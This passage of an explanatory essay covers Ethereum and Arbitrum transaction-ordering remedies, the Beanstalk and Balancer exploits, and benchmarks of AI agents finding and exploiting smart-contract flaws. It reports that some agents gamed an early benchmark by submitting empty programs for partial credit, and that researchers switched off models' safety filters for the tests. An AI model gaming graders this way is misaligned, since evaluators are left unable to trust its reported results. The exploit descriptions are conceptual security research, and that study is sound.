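But the builder can now choose to withhold the block's transactions after committing to its bid. Suppose it bids $100 for a block in which its own trades should earn $120. A few seconds later, prices elsewhere move, and the same trades would now lose $30. If the builder publishes the transactions, it loses $130. If it withholds them, it loses only the $100 bid, so it withholds them and everyone else in the block has to wait. D'Amato and colleagues call this the free option problem. They cite preliminary simulations suggesting that it could happen noticeably often, and mention penalties as a possible fix.

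Relays may not disappear either. According to *Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem*, which recommends the change for other reasons, researchers found years ago that a protocol can't completely remove the incentive to use outside relays. EIP-7732 also lets validators accept bids and promises of payment through other channels.

The proposal does little about concentration. Sigma Prime, a team that writes Ethereum software, objected that requiring a deposit makes it harder to enter a market that is already highly centralized. The one-ether minimum is probably a small obstacle, but a builder also needs enough deposited to cover its largest bid, which favors builders with more capital. In a forum discussion of *EIP-7732*, one participant asked whether the change would just move MEV-Boost's market structure into the protocol. The reply was that the flaw it fixes is the forced reliance on a trusted party.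 BlockEden.xyz's claim that the upgrade will "rewrite MEV" goes well beyond that aim, since builders will still see and order users' trades.

EIP-7732 is part of an Ethereum upgrade called Glamsterdam. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz expected the upgrade in the first half of the year, and CVJ.CH later expected it in the third quarter. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported in late November that the upgrade was running on one public test network and would reach another in December. Developers had not set a date for Ethereum itself, which still relies on MEV-Boost.

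### Inclusion lists

A separate proposal, EIP-7805, addresses censorship. Its full name is fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, or FOCIL. As Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, in *EIP-7805*, explain, a random committee of validators is responsible for the lists in each slot. The *focil-devnet-0 spec*, which describes the first test network, sets the committee's size at 16. The process has three steps:

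1. Each committee member lists transactions it sees in the public queue and broadcasts the list.
2. Whoever builds the next block combines the lists and includes the transactions.
3. Other validators refuse to vote for a block that omits a listed transaction, if the transaction was valid and would have fitted.

A builder that leaves out such a transaction therefore risks losing the whole block. The transaction only needs to be on one list. If 30% of validators are willing to list it, the chance that none of the 16 members lists it is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. Even if only 10% are willing, the chance of being left off every list is about 19%, so the transaction should get through within a few slots.

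The rule covers whether a transaction is in the block but not where in the block it goes, so a builder can include a listed trade and still sandwich it. The lists also draw on the public queue, so a user who wants this protection has to show the trade to the bots.

Ethereum doesn't use inclusion lists yet. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 8* (2026) says developers moved them out of the Glamsterdam upgrade to keep it smaller. They are now planned for the next upgrade, Hegotá, provisionally in the second quarter of 2027. According to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026), the Foundation rated them "must-ship" in September. In November, The Block reported that one researcher had urged developers to drop them and focus on protecting Ethereum against quantum computers, and that the developers hadn't yet decided.

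### Renting a fast lane on Arbitrum

Arbitrum has a single operator, which orders transactions as they arrive. This led bots to compete on speed and to send large numbers of speculative transactions. In April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, an auction for a head start:

1. Bidders submit sealed bids for a particular minute.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid to Arbitrum's DAO.
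3. During that minute, the operator accepts the winner's priority transactions immediately and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds.

The head start is most useful for arbitrage with centralized exchanges, because when prices there move, the winner can trade in an Arbitrum pool before anyone else.

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) analyzed 494,608 of these auctions, from the launch to April 2026. Two trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, won 77% of them. With Kairos, a service that resells access, they won 99.74%. The average auction had only 2.4 bids.

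Timeboost brought the DAO 2,443 ether, about $7.1 million. Wintermute paid 1,079 ether for the lane, and arbitrage during the minutes it controlled the lane earned 2,267 ether, so the DAO received a little under half of what the lane produced in that time. The real share is probably lower, because Messias and Ferreira Torres couldn't detect every kind of arbitrage.

In February 2026, Kairos began selling special access for arbitrage against outside exchanges, charging by the transaction instead of by the minute. Selini and Wintermute started buying from Kairos and bid less often themselves. Kairos then won about 91% of the auctions, and the average price fell from between $10 and $30 to $5.65.

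Suppose a minute in the fast lane is worth $40 to one firm and $30 to another. If both bid, the winner pays $30. If both buy from a reseller instead, and the highest rival bid is $5, the reseller pays $5. The firms and the reseller can share the $25 saved without breaking any auction rule. Ordinary resale is enough to do this, without the binding side contracts that can defeat fee auctions. Messias and Ferreira Torres say that the design allows collusion, but their data don't show that the firms agreed to lower the price. The firms may just have preferred to pay per transaction, since the average winner used the lane in only 11% of blocks.

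Their conclusion that Timeboost has failed to reduce spam is less certain. About 30% of fast-lane transactions failed, but the failure rate across Arbitrum as a whole fell slightly, from 13.8% before the launch to 12.6% after it. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether Timeboost caused the fall. They also found that Kairos's customers paid nothing when their transactions failed, which could let somebody fill blocks with junk almost for free.

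### First come, first served

Many people's idea of a fair order is the order in which transactions arrive. On a network with a single operator, that order is at least well defined, although users have to trust the operator to follow it. When many computers (nodes) run the network, they receive transactions at slightly different times. Suppose three nodes receive transactions *a*, *b* and *c* like this:

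| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Node 1** | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| **Node 2** | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| **Node 3** | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Suppose nodes 1 and 3 received *a* before *b*, nodes 1 and 2 received *b* before *c*, and nodes 2 and 3 received *c* before *a*. Whichever transaction goes first, two of the three nodes received another transaction before it. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the same problem in voting, and it can happen even if every node reports honestly.

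No rule can always follow the majority, because the orderings that majorities of nodes support can form a cycle. Order-fairness protocols therefore offer a weaker guarantee. Aequitas, a protocol from 2020, puts the transactions in a cycle into one batch. Under the definition in *Fair Ordering in Replicated Systems via Streaming Social Choice* (2023), if a fraction γ of the nodes received one transaction before another, the protocol never puts the later one in an earlier batch. *Proof-Carrying Fair Ordering* (2025) describes the change as a move from "before" to "no later than".

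This definition, called batch-order-fairness, does not constrain the order inside a batch. A protocol could satisfy it by putting every transaction into one huge batch, so *Fair Ordering in Replicated Systems via Streaming Social Choice* argues that the definition also needs a requirement to keep batches small. *Breaking Cycles for Scalable Fair Ordering in Blockchain Systems* (2026) describes the option of ordering each batch by a fixed rule, such as sorting by transaction identifier. Since the identifier depends on the transaction's contents, a bot could try small variations until one sorts early.

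Attackers can also create cycles on purpose. Vafadar and Khabbazian (2023), in *Condorcet Attack Against Fair Transaction Ordering*, show that two ordinary-looking transactions can be enough, even if all the nodes are honest. For example, suppose every node receives a user's transaction *x* before another user's *y*. An attacker sends *u* and *v* to the nodes at different times, so that they arrive like this:

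- Node 1 receives *x*, *y*, *u*, *v*.
- Node 2 receives *v*, *x*, *y*, *u*.
- Node 3 receives *u*, *v*, *x*, *y*.

Two of the three nodes received *y* before *u*, two received *u* before *v*, and two received *v* before *x*. All four transactions are in a cycle, so they share a batch. The protocol no longer guarantees that *x* goes before *y*, although every node received them in that order. The attack can even put transactions that users sent far apart into the same batch.

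Cycles can also delay transactions the network has already recognized, because a cycle can stretch over several blocks (*Travelers*, 2024). In *Themis*, Kelkar, Deb and colleagues (2021) designed a protocol to avoid such delays, and they believe it gives strong practical protection against front-running (trading just ahead of somebody else's order). The conference version, *Themis* (2023), requires at least 4f + 1 nodes to tolerate f faulty ones, so a network of 21 can withstand five. It also assumes a known list of nodes, whereas anyone with a deposit can become an Ethereum validator. Other protocols avoid cycles by giving each transaction a timestamp, but faulty nodes can manipulate the clocks.

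Ordering transactions exactly by arrival would still reward speed, because a bot that sees a user's trade early and has faster connections can reach most nodes before the user does. Messias and Ferreira Torres contrast Timeboost, which has handled tens of millions of transactions, with proposals that researchers have studied only in theory or simulation.

### Ordering rules that anyone can check

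A validator that ignores the arrival order is hard to catch, because it can always blame network delays. Ferreira and Parkes instead propose verifiable sequencing rules, which use the state of the pool and the transactions in a block to determine which orders are allowed. The validator still chooses the transactions and can add its own, but anyone can check the order from the public record and penalize a violation.

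Their greedy sequencing rule works as follows for a pool that trades currencies X and Y:

1. Divide the block's transactions into purchases of X and sales of X.
2. If the pool holds at least as much X as it did at the start of the block, the next trade must be a purchase. Otherwise, it must be a sale.
3. Once only purchases or only sales are left, put them in any order.

X is cheaper than at the start when the pool has more of it, which favors buyers, and more expensive when the pool has less, which favors sellers. Every trade therefore gets a price at least as good as the starting price until either the buys or the sells run out.

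In the earlier example, the pool held 1,000 of each currency, and a user wanted to sell 100 X. Suppose a bot wants to sell 50 X before the user and buy it back afterwards. The greedy rule requires a purchase to go first, and only the bot is making one. The bot pays 52.6 Y for 50 X. If it then sells the 50 X immediately, it breaks even, and the user gets 90.9 Y, the same as without the bot. If the user sells before the bot does, the user gets 100.3 Y and the bot loses 9.3 Y.

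Ferreira and Parkes also prove that no sequencing rule can prevent every free profit. For any rule, there is a starting state and a block with three user transactions in which the validator gains some currency at no cost or risk. The trades in their proof are identical, so the rule can't distinguish the validator's trades from the users', and the validator can take the best places in whatever order the rule produces.

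The greedy rule provides an example. A pool starts with 12 X and 12 Y, and the block contains three purchases of 2 X and three sales of 1 X. "Alone" is the price a trade would get if it were the only one in the block.

| Order | Owner | Trade | Price in Y | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Validator | buys 2 X | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 2 | Validator | sells 1 X | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| 3 | User A | sells 1 X | 1.09 | 0.92 |
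| 4 | User B | buys 2 X | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 5 | Validator | sells 1 X | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| 6 | User C | buys 2 X | 2.91 | 2.40 |

The validator pays 2.40 Y and receives 2.62 Y, a free gain of 0.22 Y. That money comes from user A, who would have received 1.31 Y if the block had contained only the three users' trades.

If the validator follows the greedy rule, each user's trade still gets either a price at least as good as it would have alone or a worse price from which the validator gains nothing. User A gets more than 0.92 Y. User C pays more than 2.40 Y, but only because of competition with user B, and the validator would earn the same without C's trade. Users get this protection without setting a minimum price.

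The guarantee covers pools with two currencies. Ferreira and Parkes assume that a validator doesn't manipulate prices over several blocks. The validator can still leave transactions out, and *MEV Makes Everyone Happy under Greedy Sequencing Rule* (2023) points out that validators can profit by choosing a block's contents while following the rule. *A Trilemma in AMM Mechanism Design* (2026) argues that the exchange's own smart contract should enforce the ordering rule, because the network's basic rules shouldn't depend on how a particular application works.

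### One price for everyone

Another approach is to make the sequence of orders irrelevant. In a batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a while and then executes them all at a single price. Economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions for stock exchanges to end the race for tiny speed advantages.

Suppose the pool with 1,000 of each currency receives a batch that contains the user's order to sell 100 X and a bot's orders to sell 50 X and buy 50 X. The bot's orders cancel out, so the pool takes in 100 X and pays 90.9 Y, or 0.909 Y for each X. The bot receives 45.5 Y for its sale and pays 45.5 Y for its purchase. It can't sandwich the user because the orders within a batch have no sequence.

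Batches can also help users directly. If one user wants to sell 100 X and another in the same batch wants to buy 100 X, they trade with each other at one for one, and neither moves the pool's price.

Whoever collects the orders can still profit by leaving some out. In the last example, a validator could drop the purchase. The sale would then clear at 0.909 Y and leave the pool with too much X. The validator could take the same 9.1 Y arbitrage profit as in the earlier example, unless a bot took it first. Inclusion lists would make it harder to drop orders.

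Ferreira and Parkes prefer sequencing rules because blockchains carry out transactions one at a time. A smart contract that runs batch auctions has to wait for orders and do extra computation to find the price.

### Hiding trades until the order is final

A bot cannot sandwich a trade it cannot see, and the simplest way to hide a trade is to send it privately to a service such as Flashbots Protect, which promises not to front-run it. Ferreira and Parkes note that traders adopted such services rather quickly but cannot verify that the operator keeps its promise.

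Threshold encryption replaces the promise with a lock that no single party can open:

1. A committee creates a public key for encrypting transactions. Each member holds a share of the matching secret key.
2. Users encrypt their transactions and send them to the public queue.
3. A validator puts the encrypted transactions in order, and the network makes the order final.
4. Enough committee members combine their shares to decrypt the transactions, which then run in that order.

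The designer has to choose how many shares decryption requires. Requiring more makes it harder for members to decrypt trades early but easier for them to halt the system. If decryption takes seven shares out of ten, any seven members can secretly decrypt a trade early and sell the information, perhaps without leaving evidence, and any four can halt the system by refusing to take part.

Encryption may also leave a transaction's sender, size and fee visible. If a known trading account uses a particular exchange every day, a bot can guess a lot about its encrypted transactions. Once the trades run, the new prices are public, so bots can still compete to backrun them in the next block. Bots can also probe for profits without seeing the trades, as they do on Base and Optimism. Messias and Ferreira Torres list complexity, delay and extra communication as common drawbacks of encryption and fair-ordering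 protocols.

### Comparing the remedies

| | Trust required | Delay | Left to extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MEV-Boost** | Relays and builders | Little | Nearly everything, including sandwiches |
| **EIP-7732** | Builders, with users' trades | An extra slot or more if a builder withholds a block | The same, plus the builder's free option |
| **Inclusion lists** | One willing committee member | Usually a slot or a few | Everything except gains from censorship |
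| **Timeboost** | The operator and auctioneer | 200 milliseconds for those without the lane | Arbitrage, especially against outside prices |
| **Order-fairness** | A large majority of nodes | Extra communication, and longer waits in cycles | Gains from speed, and from the order inside batches |
| **Greedy rule** | None for the order, but the validator picks the contents | Little | Small free profits, and gains from omitting trades |
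| **Batch auctions** | Whoever collects the orders | Until the batch closes | Arbitrage between batches, and gains from omitting orders |
| **Encrypted queue** | Enough key holders | Time to decrypt | Backruns and speculative transactions |

Some of these remedies work better together. D'Amato and colleagues designed EIP-7732 to be compatible with inclusion lists, and an encrypted batch auction would make it harder to choose which orders to leave out. Chitra's mathematical results suggest that neither fair ordering nor a market for ordering rights can by itself deal with extractable value if transactions can have arbitrarily complicated payoffs. He concludes that ordering rules have to suit particular applications. The greedy rule, for instance, relies on every trade being a purchase or sale of the same currency.

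None of the remedies eliminates arbitrage against outside exchanges, because that arbitrage doesn't depend on seeing or reordering a user's trade. Removing it would require changing how blockchain exchanges set their prices.

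## Exploits of published protocol code, by people and by AI agents

Ordering transactions fairly doesn't protect users of a contract whose code sends funds to the wrong person. A typical sandwich attack takes a few dollars from one trade, but a flaw in a contract can let someone take all its funds in a single transaction.

### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a use of a protocol that its code permits but its designer did not intend, at other users' expense. This excludes several things that people loosely call hacks. Emptying an account with a stolen secret key is not an exploit, because the code is supposed to give whoever holds the key control of the account. Arbitrage and liquidation don't count, because designers rely on them. Using a flaw to withdraw money and then returning it to its owners doesn't count either, because it isn't at their expense.

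A coding error is the simplest case. If a contract rounds in the wrong direction and overpays, the code permits a payment that nobody intended.

An attacker can exploit a contract by manipulating a price it relies on, even if every line of its code is correct. Suppose a lending contract values collateral at the current price in the earlier pool of 1,000 X and 1,000 Y. If someone buys 500 X for 1,000 Y, the pool then holds 500 X and 2,000 Y, and the price of X rises from 1 Y to 4 Y. The contract will now lend four times as much against each X as before. If the borrower never repays, the lenders are left with collateral worth much less than the loan. This is an exploit because the designer wanted the contract to use a price that reflected what X was worth. The 2022 attack on the exchange Mango Markets also relied on a manipulated price.

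A voting rule used as written is the hardest case. Suppose a rule lets two-thirds of the votes approve any proposal, and somebody with that many votes awards themselves the treasury. The code doesn't record whether its designer accepted this risk, so one has to check the documentation or the designer's public statements. Somebody could satisfy the rule by buying votes over a year or by borrowing them for a few seconds, but few designers would have intended to allow the borrowing.

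### The assumptions that fail

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, classify 541 real incidents from 2020 to 2026 by what was wrong in the code.

| Type | Share of incidents | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | 32% | The contract's own arithmetic is right, or close enough |
| Price manipulation | 23% | The price at this moment is what the asset is worth |
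| Access control | 18% | Only authorized people can call a powerful function |
| Input validation | 17% | Callers supply honest and sensible values |
| Reentrancy | 9% | One call finishes before the next begins |

Reentrancy can occur when a contract sends money before it updates its records. The recipient's program can then withdraw again while the records still show the full balance. Missing input validation let an attacker make $8.6 million from SafeMoon, a token project, in March 2023. The project's function for destroying tokens let callers destroy other people's tokens.

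Attackers took about $1.1 billion in these incidents. The average was $2.1 million per incident, but the median was $49,000. The largest incident, at $513 million, made up nearly half the total.

Huang and colleagues say that their five types cover everything and require no subjective judgment, which seems too strong. An AI agent first labeled the cases, and human reviewers then made 141 corrections, some because the line between accounting errors and price manipulation was unclear. Almost every case took place within one transaction, so the cases are missing attacks on voting systems, which usually take several transactions.

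### Beanstalk: a majority that lasted one transaction

Beanstalk was an Ethereum protocol that issued a currency called Bean and tried to keep its price at $1. People who deposited Bean or certain related tokens received votes in proportion to their deposits. They voted on proposals, which could contain code that would run with control over the protocol's assets.

gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, describes two ways to carry out a proposal. Normally, voting closed first, and anyone could then trigger a proposal that had won a majority. In an emergency, anyone could trigger a proposal after one day, while voting was still open, if it had two-thirds of the votes. The emergency route presumably existed so that the community could fix urgent problems.

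The attacker got the votes with flash loans. A flash loan is one that the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction as if it had never happened, so a lender can safely lend a fortune to a stranger without collateral. The attack went like this:

1. On April 16, 2022, the attacker deposited enough Bean to submit proposals and submitted two. One donated $250,000 to Ukraine. The other transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.
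2. A day later, the attacker took out flash loans of more than $1 billion and converted them into deposits, which gave them about 79% of the votes.
3. In the same transaction, the attacker triggered the emergency route, and Beanstalk's contract sent the assets.
4. The attacker withdrew the deposits, repaid the loans and kept the rest.

A newcomer needs twice as many votes as everyone else combined to reach two-thirds of the vote. That is normally a serious obstacle, but here the attacker had to hold the deposits for only one transaction.

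Fortune (2022) gives the loss as $182 million, an estimate by the security firm PeckShield. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the loss of users' non-Beanstalk assets at about $77 million. According to gmhacker.eth, Beanstalk's team destroyed the rest. Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, attributes the gap to loan repayments, fees and trading costs. gmhacker.eth's explanation is more convincing, because repaying borrowed money doesn't cost the protocol anything.

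Stephens points out that the contract did what its code required. The mistake was to treat whoever held deposits at that moment as a lasting member of the community. The usual fix is to count votes from a snapshot of everybody's holdings, taken at or shortly before the start of voting, so that votes borrowed later don't count. Snapshots don't stop someone from buying a majority in advance or bribing existing voters. As Stephens says, the flash loan made the attack cheap, but any large enough holder could have carried it out.

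The malicious proposal also directed Beanstalk to run code at an address that was still empty when the attacker submitted the proposal, so nobody could tell from reading the public text what it would do.

The Verge Today's *Beanstalk dismissed governance attacks lost 182 million* reports that chat logs and video show Beanstalk's founders dismissing warnings about this kind of attack, although its developers called the problem "previously-unknown". According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, Omniscia, an outside firm that had audited Beanstalk, said the code in use differed from what it had audited, but the developers disputed this.

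### Balancer: a rounding error that sat in public for four years

Balancer is an exchange on several blockchains. Some of its pools hold assets that should trade at a nearly fixed rate, such as ether and a token that represents ether on deposit with validators. On November 3, 2025, an attacker drained many of these pools.

Smart contracts usually calculate in whole numbers of a token's smallest unit. One ether is a billion billion units. Before pricing a swap, a Balancer pool multiplied each amount by an exchange rate and dropped any fraction of a unit. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give about 1.058 as a typical rate from the attack. At that rate, 17 units become 17.99, which the pool cut to 17, an error of 5.5% of the correct value. For 17 whole tokens, rounding would still remove less than one unit, a negligible share.

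An error of one unit is profitable only if an attacker can make it large compared with the trade and repeat it many times. Balancer let traders make a series of swaps and settle only the net result at the end. Within such a series, the attacker could temporarily use pool shares they didn't own to reduce the pool's balances to almost nothing. They then made many tiny swaps in which the pool charged too little. The errors added up until the final settlement credited the attacker with most of the pool's funds.

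Each of these rules was reasonable when written. A comment in the code read, "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". An earlier version also stated that there would be no rounding error unless somebody replaced the function that supplied the multiplier. In 2021, Balancer's developers replaced that function in several kinds of pool so that the multiplier would include exchange rates.

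Four audit firms reviewed parts of this version of Balancer. OpenZeppelin's audits didn't cover the pools that the attacker later drained. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says that the firm reported the same flaw in another kind of pool in October 2021, but gave it an "undetermined severity" because it couldn't tell whether anyone could profit from it. Trail of Bits audited the drained pools in 2022, but the agreed scope excluded their shared math code. Both firms sell audits and were defending their own record, but their accounts agree that the flaw fell outside their reviews or that nobody followed it up.

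Trail of Bits adds that in 2021 the industry didn't consider rounding a serious risk. That changed in 2023, when an attacker used a rounding flaw to drain the protocol Hundred Finance. Other protocols had the same flaw, and attackers used it against Sonne Finance in 2024.

Trail of Bits puts the Balancer loss at more than $100 million, while Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) quotes a security firm's estimate of about $128 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives a total of over $125 million, including losses at other projects that had copied Balancer's code, and says about $45 million was reportedly recovered. BlockSec attributes the loss to price manipulation made possible by rounding. Under Huang and colleagues' definitions, it would be an accounting error, because the contract's own arithmetic was wrong.

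### AI agents as attackers

Smart contracts are convenient for testing AI agents because nobody loses real money in the test. Researchers can make a private copy of a blockchain as it stood just before a real attack, let an agent try to take the money, and measure how much it gets.

Huang and colleagues set agents three tasks:

- **Detection.** The agent gets a contract's address and must name both the faulty function and the type of flaw.
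- **Exploitation.** Huang and colleagues tell the agent the function and the type of flaw. It must write a working attack, and its score is its profit as a share of the real attacker's, up to 100%.
- **Patching.** The agent also sees the real attack. It must write new code that blocks the attack and still lets past legitimate transactions succeed.

The agents had up to 30 minutes per case and could test their work repeatedly. Where possible, Huang and colleagues switched off the models' safety filters. The table shows the average scores of five of the ten agents.

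| | Detection | Exploitation | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.9% | 37.4% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 20.2% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 36.6% | 7.4% |

(The older GPT-5.2 has a patching score of 24.5% in one of the benchmark's tables and 17.5% in another, so it's unclear whether GPT-5.5 was really the best at patching.)

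GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulated money across the 200 cases in the exploitation task, at a cost of $2.39 per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro came fairly close for $0.37 per case. These sums are a poor guide to what a criminal could earn, because Huang and colleagues chose contracts they knew were vulnerable and told the agents where to look.

Gemini's patches blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but nearly all the patches also broke the contract for its ordinary users. An early version of the benchmark gave partial credit for any attack program that compiled, and some agents exploited this rule by submitting empty programs.

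OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released *EVMbench* in February 2026. It tests AI agents on 120 flaws that human auditors found in paid contests. The best agent detected 45.6% of them and exploited 72.2% of a smaller set. *EVMbench* concludes that the main obstacle for agents was finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated these tests with more combinations of models and supporting software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best exploitation score, 61.1%. They then gave five agents 22 real incidents that had happened after the models' release. The best detection rate was 65%, but none of the 110 exploitation attempts made a profit, even though each agent had six hours per incident. The agents mostly read code without settling on a plan, or gave up after their transactions kept failing.

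### Why the results differ so much

One possible reason is that the models may have read about the flaws of the projects in *EVMbench* during training, since about 36 of the 40 projects date from before August 2025. The 22 incidents were too recent to be in the training data.

But this can't be the whole explanation. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in research programs run by MATS and Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. Claude Opus 4.5 wasn't told what the flaws were, but it succeeded on 13 of the 20 contracts that attackers had exploited after its training data ended.

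Claude Opus 4.5 is also older than the models that failed on all 22 incidents, so model age doesn't explain those failures either. Opus 4.6 was one of the models that failed, yet it scored 37.4% on exploitation in *CyberChainBench*. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because an agent that fails all 22 times could plausibly have a true success rate as high as 15%, but hardly 37%.

That leaves the choice of cases and the way the researchers ran the tests.

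| | SCONE-bench, recent cases | 22 incidents | *CyberChainBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the flaw | No | No | Function and type |
| Time per attempt | 60 minutes | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| Attempts | Best of 8 | 1 | Best result within the time |
| Best agent | 65% of contracts | 0% of incidents | 43.7% of the attacker's profit |

Xiao and colleagues also gave each agent a million units of the blockchain's currency at the start, whereas in the 22 incidents agents had to obtain the tokens they needed for the attack themselves, often by arranging a flash loan. All or nearly all agents could detect the flaws in six of these incidents, yet none of the six led to a profitable attack. The difficulty of assembling the money and the steps needed to exploit a flaw probably explains much of this failure. Hints also improved results in *EVMbench*, where GPT-5.2's exploitation score rose from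 62.5% to 95.8% when the researchers told it about the flaw and how they would grade the attack.

The zero result is for early 2026 agents given one attempt and no help on a small sample, so it doesn't rule out real attacks by AI agents. A criminal could supply starting money, make many attempts and use newer models.

Huang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of training data by separating the 86 cases from 2025 or later. On these, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% to 20.9%, while its exploitation score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. They say all these cases came after every model's training data ended, which is doubtful because Xiao and colleagues used June 2025 as the cutoff for the older Opus 4.5. The real drop on unfamiliar cases could therefore be larger.

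### Searching for new flaws

Xiao and colleagues also looked for flaws that nobody had reported. In October 2025, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently published contracts. Both agents found the same two flaws, with attacks worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so the average profit was $109 per flaw.

In one contract, a function that was supposed to calculate a user's rewards also credited the caller with extra tokens each time it ran. In the other, anyone could claim fees if the creator of a token hadn't named a recipient. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether that attacker used AI.

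The profit was tiny, but costs were falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) needed for a successful attack fell by about 70%. Xiao and colleagues also report that the simulated money agents could take from contracts exploited in 2025 doubled every 1.3 months. This doubling time is much less reliable, because two contracts account for 92% of the money.

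### Whether open code favors attackers or defenders

The usual argument for publishing code is that honest people can find its flaws first. Brener and colleagues say that OpenZeppelin alone has found more than 700 serious flaws before the code was deployed. The figure comes from a company that sells audits, but honest reviewers do find flaws first. Lists of exploits include only successful attacks, so we can't tell from them how many attacks public review prevented.

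Developers also have a cost advantage over attackers. GPT-5 spent an average of $1,738 searching about 1,400 contracts for each flaw it found. A developer needs to check only one contract, at an average of $1.22 per run, and can do so before the contract holds any money.

But a clean result isn't very reassuring, because the best agents miss half or more of the known flaws in most of these tests. Peng and colleagues also note that neither their tests nor *EVMbench* penalizes false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker can try each suspected flaw on a private copy of the blockchain and discard those that aren't profitable. A developer has to decide what to do about a flaw like Balancer's, which might be harmless.

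A contract in use also becomes easier to attack over time, because its code stays the same while the people and programs reading it improve. Balancer's rounding flaw was public for about four years before anyone exploited it on this scale. CUPOD has a similar weakness, since two copies stop cooperating once they can search long enough proofs. Trail of Bits recommends updating a protocol's tests after every new kind of attack, though this only helps if somebody can act on the results.

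Often nobody can fix a flaw in a contract once it is deployed. In 388 of Huang and colleagues' 541 incidents, the contract had no mechanism for replacing its code. Users of such a contract have to move their money out, and attackers who see a public warning to do so learn that there is a flaw to find. Developers can build in a way to replace or pause the code, but then users have to trust whoever controls that mechanism.

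Even where a contract can be changed, the repair may be hard to write. The best agents in *CyberChainBench* fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, even when given the real attack. GPT-5.2 did much better on *EVMbench*, fixing 90.2% of the flaws when the researchers explained what was broken. One likely reason for the difference is that patches in *CyberChainBench* had to work with real past transactions, while *EVMbench* used each project's own tests.

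Hiding the source code wouldn't solve the problem. In 116 of the 541 incidents, attackers exploited code that was public only in compiled form. Xiao and colleagues expect AI agents to get better at analyzing compiled software, which would make secrecy even less useful.

Open code seems to favor careful developers before a contract goes into use and attackers afterwards, especially if nobody can change the contract.

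### The reward for reporting a flaw

Many protocols offer a bounty to people who report flaws privately. Suppose a flaw puts an amount V at risk, a thief expects to keep a share s of it, and the risk of punishment is equivalent to a cost of F. For somebody who cares only about money, reporting is better if the bounty B satisfies

> B > sV − F

If V is $49,000, the median in Huang and colleagues' incidents, even a modest fear of prosecution may make reporting the better choice. If V is $100 million, s is one half and F is $5 million, the bounty has to exceed $45 million. Few projects could pay that, so for the largest flaws they depend on the finder's honesty or on making theft harder to get away with.

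Someone who finds a flaw may also be unable to reach the contract's developers. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers of the first contract and got no reply, and they found no way to contact the developers of the second. An honest finder can then either leave the money at risk or take it before an attacker does and return it. An anonymous rescuer took and returned the money in the first contract.

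Taking funds to save them can look just like theft at the time. Balancer had adopted a Safe Harbor agreement, which sets terms for people who rescue funds during an attack. ForkLog quotes an assessment that the agreement "significantly improved response speed and coordination".

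## Whether an exploit that the code permits is legitimate

How much punishment a thief risks depends partly on whether courts regard an exploit as theft at all. People who take money through a flaw in a contract often reply that the code allowed it. The slogan for this view is "code is law", and the argument behind it goes roughly like this:

1. A protocol's code is public, so anyone can read it before putting money in.
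2. People who put money in consent to what the code does.
3. The code is the whole agreement. Nothing the designer wrote elsewhere, or had in mind, adds to it.
4. Therefore, whatever the code permits is allowed, and users who lose money that way have no grounds for complaint.

The slogan "code is law" comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who meant something else by it. In his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, he argued that software regulates people's behavior much as law does, alongside markets and social norms. A password requirement keeps strangers out of a website whether or not a statute forbids them to enter. Lessig wanted the public to scrutinize programmers because they can impose rules that no legislature has debated. Someone can accept this argument and still think that draining a pool through a rounding error is stealing.

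### The case for letting the code decide

*All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019) describes three fears about ordinary contracts that make code attractive. Judges may read the same words differently, somebody may bribe or threaten a judge, and the losing side may hide its money or leave the country. A vending machine avoids all three because it dispenses the candy when the buyer inserts $1.50, cannot be bribed, and gives nobody candy without payment. A blockchain also lets users inspect the program, and no single technician has the equivalent of a key to the cash box.

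Traders can work out in advance what a contract will do and test their prediction on a private copy. The contract also applies the same rules to everyone, so a pool's formula gives a bank and a teenager the same price.

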